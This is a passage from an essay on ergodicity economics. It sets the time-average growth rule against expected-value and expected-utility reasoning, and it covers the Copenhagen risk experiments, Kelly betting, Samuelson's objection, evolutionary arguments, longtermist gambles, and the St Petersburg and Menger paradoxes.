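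The rule is about the long run, and anyone who played B for tens of thousands of rounds would probably be ruined. A defender could make this point, but it means that the rule needs a horizon long enough for rare disasters to occur. The same difficulty arises for natural selection in a finite population.

### Testing the prediction

Toda's other criticism, that ergodicity economics has produced few testable implications, was too harsh even in 2023. If people maximise time-average growth, they should be indifferent to risk when gambles add fixed sums to their wealth and behave as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiply it. This prediction about behaviour does not follow from Kelly's rule or from Lewontin and Cohen's result, and researchers in Copenhagen have tested it twice.

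They measured risk aversion with a parameter, η, which is 0 for a linear utility function and 1 for a logarithmic one. Time-average decision theory therefore predicts that a person's η will rise from 0 to 1 when they move from additive to multiplicative gambles, whereas η would not change if the person had one fixed utility function.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) reported the first experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They gave 18 participants about $155 on each of two days. Participants watched abstract images change their wealth, by fixed sums on one day and by fixed proportions on the other. They then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each a pair of images with equal odds. They did not see the outcomes, and a computer applied ten randomly selected gambles to their wealth at the end. The most likely values of η were 0.15 for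 additive gambles and 1.15 for multiplicative ones. Every participant's estimate was higher for multiplicative gambles, by an average of 1.001 (95 percent interval 0.83 to 1.17).

The raw choices only partly support the theory. In 25 choices each day, a person with linear utility would choose one gamble and a person with logarithmic utility would choose the other. In these cases, participants made the logarithmic choice 72 percent of the time with multiplicative gambles and 49 percent of the time with additive gambles. The theory predicts a preference for the linear choice with additive gambles, but participants showed no clear preference.

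Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the study, objected that it treated each choice as if it were the only one, although participants received only a final sum that depended on many choices. That sum also had upper and lower limits, so wealth was neither fully additive nor fully multiplicative. They also suggested that participants may have been more cautious only because people find the effect of repeated multiplication harder to work out and tend to avoid gambles with unclear odds. This could explain why caution increased, but it doesn't predict that η would rise by almost exactly 1.

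The second experiment addressed several of these problems. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, registered their design in advance and analysed 58 participants, who made 160 choices in each condition. Participants could see their wealth throughout, and every choice changed it immediately. The group estimate of η was 0.099 for additive gambles (95 percent interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.062 for multiplicative ones (0.66 to 1.46). Again, every participant's estimate was higher in the multiplicative condition. People who were more cautious than others in one condition also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

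This is good evidence that the type of gamble changes how people take risks, and the match with the predicted values is impressive. The two experiments are not fully independent, since Oliver Hulme worked on both and Peters is an author of the second. The second experiment still used images instead of stated sums, which Collins considers a source of ambiguity. Discussing the 2024 preprint, Collins adds that the payment scheme gave participants a diminishing return on extra points, which could encourage caution, particularly where wealth varies widely.

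Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports a Brussels experiment in which participants were more cautious with multiplicative gambles only when they decided under time pressure. Skjold and colleagues also cite an experiment by Haghani and Dewey in which people bet repeatedly on a biased coin. They staked about 15 percent of their money on average, against a Kelly stake of 20 percent, but their bets varied widely and the experiment had no additive condition for comparison.

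The estimates of η from the Copenhagen experiment treat wealth in the game as a person's whole wealth, but participants also had savings and future income. Someone whose other resources are many times larger than the prize would maximise the growth of their total wealth by being close to risk-neutral in both conditions, because even a large proportional loss in the game barely changes the total. The participants instead behaved as if their wealth in the game were separate from their other resources. Collins points out that explaining this requires some psychology, which Peters had hoped to do without.

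## What the result implies for maximising expected value

Suppose someone can bet ten times at even money, winning each bet with probability 0.6, and chooses each time what fraction of their current wealth to stake. The Kelly criterion gives a stake of 20 percent. The table compares that stake with two larger ones.

| Stake each time | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending ahead |
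|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 times the start | 1.22 times | 63% |
| 50% | 2.59 times | 0.71 times | 38% |
| 100% | 6.19 times | 0 | 0.6% |

An agent who values every extra dollar equally ranks these options by expected wealth and stakes everything each time. Over ten bets, this agent has a 99.4 percent chance of losing everything and a 0.6 percent chance of ending with 1,024 times the starting sum. The average result is 6.19 times the starting sum, which someone who stakes 20 percent each time reaches only by winning all ten bets.

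Ergodicity economics suggests an argument that the linear agent is making a mistake, because the stakes compound over many bets and the typical outcome is what matters in a long compounding series.

### Compounding and repetition

The stakes compound in this example, but many choices happen only once or involve fixed sums. When the sums are fixed, Peters's rule agrees with the linear agent. For a single choice, two bets with the same possible outcomes can get different verdicts under the rule. A person with $100 who tosses Peters's coin once ends with either $150 or $60, but under the rule they should accept the bet if the stakes are fixed sums and refuse it if they are percentages.

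Repeated bets are hard to distinguish from single ones, which is a problem for a defender who replies that the rule is only for repeated bets. The economics researcher Matt Ford points out that one can rewrite any finite series of bets as a single bet if only the final result matters. Two tosses of Peters's coin are equivalent to one gamble with a 25 percent chance of losing 64 percent, a 50 percent chance of losing 10 percent and a 25 percent chance of gaining 125 percent. Someone who uses expected value for single bets and growth rates for repeated ones would therefore have to both accept and refuse this gamble.

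*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that defends ergodicity economics, argues that a rational agent can give up the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. But the $100 example raises a more basic problem, because the two tosses have the same final outcomes with the same probabilities. To treat them differently, a person has to care about the process that produces their wealth as well as the wealth. Someone could have that preference, but the mathematics of growth doesn't show that everyone should.

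Repetition doesn't automatically change which bets are worth taking. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson discussed people who refuse one bet but would accept a hundred like it. Under expected utility theory, someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth they might reach should refuse the whole series. They would refuse the last bet whatever had happened before, so a hundred bets are worth no more to them than ninety-nine. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet, so the whole series is worth no more to them than not betting at all.

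Similar reasoning supports the linear agent. Before the tenth bet, staking everything turns wealth of w into an expected 1.2w. This is still linear in w, so staking everything is also best before the ninth bet, and so on back to the first.

Long-run results can also take many bets to appear. A person who stakes 20 percent needs roughly 270 bets to have a 95 percent chance of finishing with more than they started with. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that maximising the geometric mean can produce better results within a moderate number of plays when risk is low, but may take far longer in risky ventures.

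Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes 1,000 simulated investors who each made 700 bets with an average profit of 14 percent on the stake. When the investors followed the Kelly criterion, 870 finished ahead and 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but one turned 1,000 into 18. When they staked half as much, 954 finished ahead, but only one gained more than a hundredfold. Choosing between these policies still requires a view on how much risk is worth taking.

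Ziemba also cites a defence of the long-run argument by the economist Harry Markowitz. Markowitz argues that, with probability one, the portfolio with the higher expected log return eventually moves ahead and stays ahead for ever. He adds that an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon need not choose that portfolio.

### Samuelson's objection

Even a very long compounding series doesn't by itself show that the typical outcome is what matters. Samuelson (2011, first published in 1971) accepts in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* that the strategy with the highest geometric mean is "virtually certain" to end ahead over a long enough sequence. But that strategy doesn't necessarily have the highest expected utility, which also depends on how much people gain or lose in the remaining cases.

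Fight Finance's teaching note *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages* gives numbers from Samuelson's article. Each round, one investment multiplies money by 2.70 or 0.30 with equal probability, and a safer one by 1.44 or 0.81. The riskier investment has an arithmetic mean of 1.5 and a geometric mean of 0.9, compared with 1.125 and 1.08 for the safer one. If the same coin toss decides both, the safer investment has about a 99 percent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds.

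Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of their wealth. This makes them averse to risk, though less so than logarithmic utility would. Their expected utility grows by a factor of about 1.095 per round with the riskier investment and 1.05 with the safer one. After 100 rounds, the riskier investment has about 69 times as much expected utility, even though a typical investor in it has lost almost everything. The gap widens with every round, so a longer horizon makes the geometric mean a worse guide for this investor.

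Samuelson shows that the geometric-mean strategy is optimal for someone with logarithmic utility but suboptimal over every horizon for someone whose utility is a power of wealth. In the ten-bet example, someone with square-root utility would stake about 38 percent each time, and someone whose utility is −1 divided by wealth would stake about 10 percent. Recommending 20 percent to everyone is therefore a claim about how much risk people should want, which the law of large numbers can't establish.

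Toda observes that this kind of objection won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility theory. That seems right, but they still need a reason to choose growth over other measures of long-run success. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes one, the mean log growth rate divided by its standard deviation. By this measure, the best choice for the same even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning is not to bet at all.

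In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters complains that people can use the freedom to choose a utility function to justify reckless behaviour. The linear agent is a fair example, since expected utility theory doesn't condemn their choice, but the theory doesn't require anyone to share their preferences. Someone with square-root utility would refuse to stake everything even once, because the bet's expected utility is 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, which is less than the utility of 1 they get from keeping their money.

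### Evolved attitudes to risk

Natural selection might seem to give the missing reason to maximise growth. If ancestors who maximised geometric-mean fitness left more descendants, perhaps caution about compounding risks is more than a matter of taste.

Collins imagines an animal that breeds once, in a valley or on a plateau, and has three offspring. In 75 percent of generations the sun kills all offspring on the plateau, and in the rest a flood kills all those in the valley. If every animal breeds in the valley, they average 2.25 surviving offspring each, but the first flood wipes out the population. The type with the highest long-run growth sends 75 percent of its members to the valley and 25 percent to the plateau, giving a geometric mean of about 1.71 surviving offspring per animal.

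An animal that breeds on the plateau has only 0.75 surviving offspring on average, compared with 2.25 in the valley. But when the population is split in the best proportions, both choices give a parent's offspring the same expected share of the next generation. Collins takes the explanation from the biologist Alan Grafen. Offspring that survive on the plateau do so in generations with few other survivors, so each makes up a larger share of the population. With N animals, the expected share is 0.75/(0.75N) for a parent in the valley and 0.25/(0.25N) for one on the plateau, and both equal 1/N.

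An animal that cared about its share of the next generation would be indifferent between the two places, but one that cared only about its number of surviving offspring would choose the valley. Selection favours a type whose members are split between the two places, but that doesn't give each member a reason to want the split.

Collins notes that the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have used this biological research to study how preferences evolve. If human attitudes to risk evolved in this way, one would expect people to be warier of risks that their relatives share than of independent risks of the same size. Time-average decision theory does not distinguish between the two, so it implies that each individual should refuse Peters's coin toss even when the risks are independent and the type that accepts it spreads, as in Collins's simulation.

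Selection therefore supports the growth rule for people only in some circumstances. Even then, explaining why people dislike a risk doesn't by itself give them a reason to avoid it. People may have excellent reasons to fear ruin, such as hunger or the loss of a home, but those reasons would still hold if the fear had evolved differently.

### Altruists and long odds

Linear preferences are harder to dismiss when someone is acting for others. A second fortune may add little to its owner's life, but many altruists believe that saving a second thousand lives is worth as much as saving the first. This can lead them to accept a low chance of success when the expected good is large, particularly if they are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future.

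The economist Tyler Cowen asked the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, about a gamble with a 90 percent chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10 percent chance of ending the world. If the world plays 200 times, expected happiness rises by a factor of more than 10⁵¹, but the chance that the world survives is about 1 in 1.4 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, told interviewers that he would take a similar gamble with only a 51 percent chance of success.

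Some effective altruists have proposed ergodicity economics as a remedy. They would use expected value for single choices and for benefits that add up, and growth rates for repeated gambles that compound. They could then refuse Cowen's series without saying that additional lives are worth less. Supporters also apply the idea to "virus hunting", in which laboratories look for dangerous viruses to help researchers prepare vaccines. Each grant might have a high expected value, but repeated grants would increase the chance that a virus escapes.

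Ford's point about rewriting bets applies here too, because the 200 gambles are equivalent to a single gamble with a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of multiplying happiness by 2²⁰⁰. Under the proposal, an altruist should refuse the series but accept the equivalent single gamble. An altruist who values happiness linearly has no reason to refuse either, since the rare success is large enough to outweigh all the failures. To refuse both, they would have to accept that extra happiness counts for less when there is already a lot of it, or that risk itself matters.

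Critics also object that Peters's rule cannot compare additive bets with multiplicative ones. Suppose one bet offers even chances of gaining $2 or losing $1, while another offers a 99 percent chance of multiplying one's money by 100 and a 1 percent chance of losing 0.0001 percent of it. Almost everyone would prefer the second bet. But Peters's rule evaluates the first in dollars per round and the second as a proportional growth rate, and these have no common unit.

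A defender could answer that compound growth always overtakes steady addition eventually. That ranks the two bets, but the ranking doesn't depend on how long overtaking takes. By this rule, someone with $1,000 should prefer growth of 0.1 percent a round to an extra $1,000 a round, although the growing fortune would take more than 9,000 rounds to catch up. This is a serious problem for longtermists, who often have to compare steady benefits, such as lives saved by malaria nets, with changes that might compound over centuries.

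How much caution altruists need also depends on whether they share their risks. In an example from Bernoulli's 1738 paper, which Stearns quotes, a merchant can pay 800 rubles to insure a cargo worth 10,000 rubles that has a 5 percent chance of being lost. With logarithmic utility, the merchant should buy the insurance only if their other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. By the same calculation, a merchant with 100,000 rubles in other wealth should pay at most about 523 rubles, little more than the expected loss of 500.

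A small donor among thousands is in a similar position to the rich merchant. If donors support projects that succeed or fail independently, one failure hardly affects the total good they do, so even a group that wants steady growth can let each donor come close to maximising expected value. This no longer holds if the donors all depend on the same fortune or the same mistaken theory. Human extinction is the clearest case of a shared risk, since no other project would survive to make up for the loss. The case for the growth rule's caution is therefore strongest for extinction risks, although the rule handles total ruin badly.

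### Total ruin and enormous prizes

If any possible outcome multiplies wealth by zero, the geometric mean is zero, however unlikely that outcome is. A gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin therefore ranks the same as one with a 99 percent chance, and both rank below a guaranteed loss of 99.9 percent of wealth. Repeated forever, either gamble would almost surely end in ruin. Over any human timescale, though, the two gambles are very different, and their expected values reflect that difference.

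This matters for longtermists because humanity faces some chance of extinction whatever it does. If extinction counts as a factor of zero, all their options score zero and the growth rule can't rank them. One could compare the chances of ruin first and consider growth only to break ties, but then even the smallest reduction in extinction risk would outweigh any other benefit. Ford objects that treating ruin as a special case would mean either dropping everything to prevent a catastrophic asteroid strike or having no way to make decisions while one is possible. Ford also notes that a gambler with limited cash can be ruined for the night, yet ordinary analysis seems adequate for the gambler's decisions.

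The growth rule has the opposite problem with enormous prizes, because the logarithm has no upper limit. Suppose a gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of multiplying wealth by exp(10⁷), a number with more than four million digits, and otherwise leaves wealth unchanged. The expected change in log wealth is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁷ = 10, about the same as for a guaranteed 22,026-fold gain. The rule therefore ranks the gamble above a guaranteed 20,000-fold gain.

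Anyone who took the gamble 100,000 times would still have about a 90 percent chance of gaining nothing. Over that many rounds, the gamble typically turns out far worse than the certain gain, even though the gamble has the higher geometric mean. An agent who cares about typical results within a lifetime would have to reject the growth rule here.

The same difficulty appears in the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expectation is infinite. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, and therefore under Peters's rule, someone with $1,000 would pay at most about $10.95 to play.

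The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough. If heads on toss n pays exp(2ⁿ) dollars, each possible result contributes at least 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected log of final wealth, as long as the fee doesn't exceed the player's existing wealth. The sum is infinite again, so under the growth rule the player should pay any fee they can afford. Toda quotes Peters and Gell-Mann's verdict that "Menger did decision theory a crucial disservice", but prizes that grow fast enough do recreate the paradox for any utility function without an upper limit.

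Nobody could pay such prizes, but the same reply works for the linear agent in the original game. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected prize is only $41.

Another reply is to cap utility, which removes the paradox but conflicts with the growth rule. Samuelson shows that if utility is capped and is finite at zero wealth, it cannot be optimal to stake the same fraction of wealth, however large or small that wealth is. The best strategy usually takes more risk than the growth rule recommends when wealth is low and less when wealth is high.

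In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence about the far future plausibly supports a probability distribution under which expected value theory can't rank any option above another. Wilkinson says that sensitivity to risk might make such options comparable, but ultimately prefers to extend expected value theory. A longtermist who adopted logarithmic utility instead would still have to deal with Menger's games.
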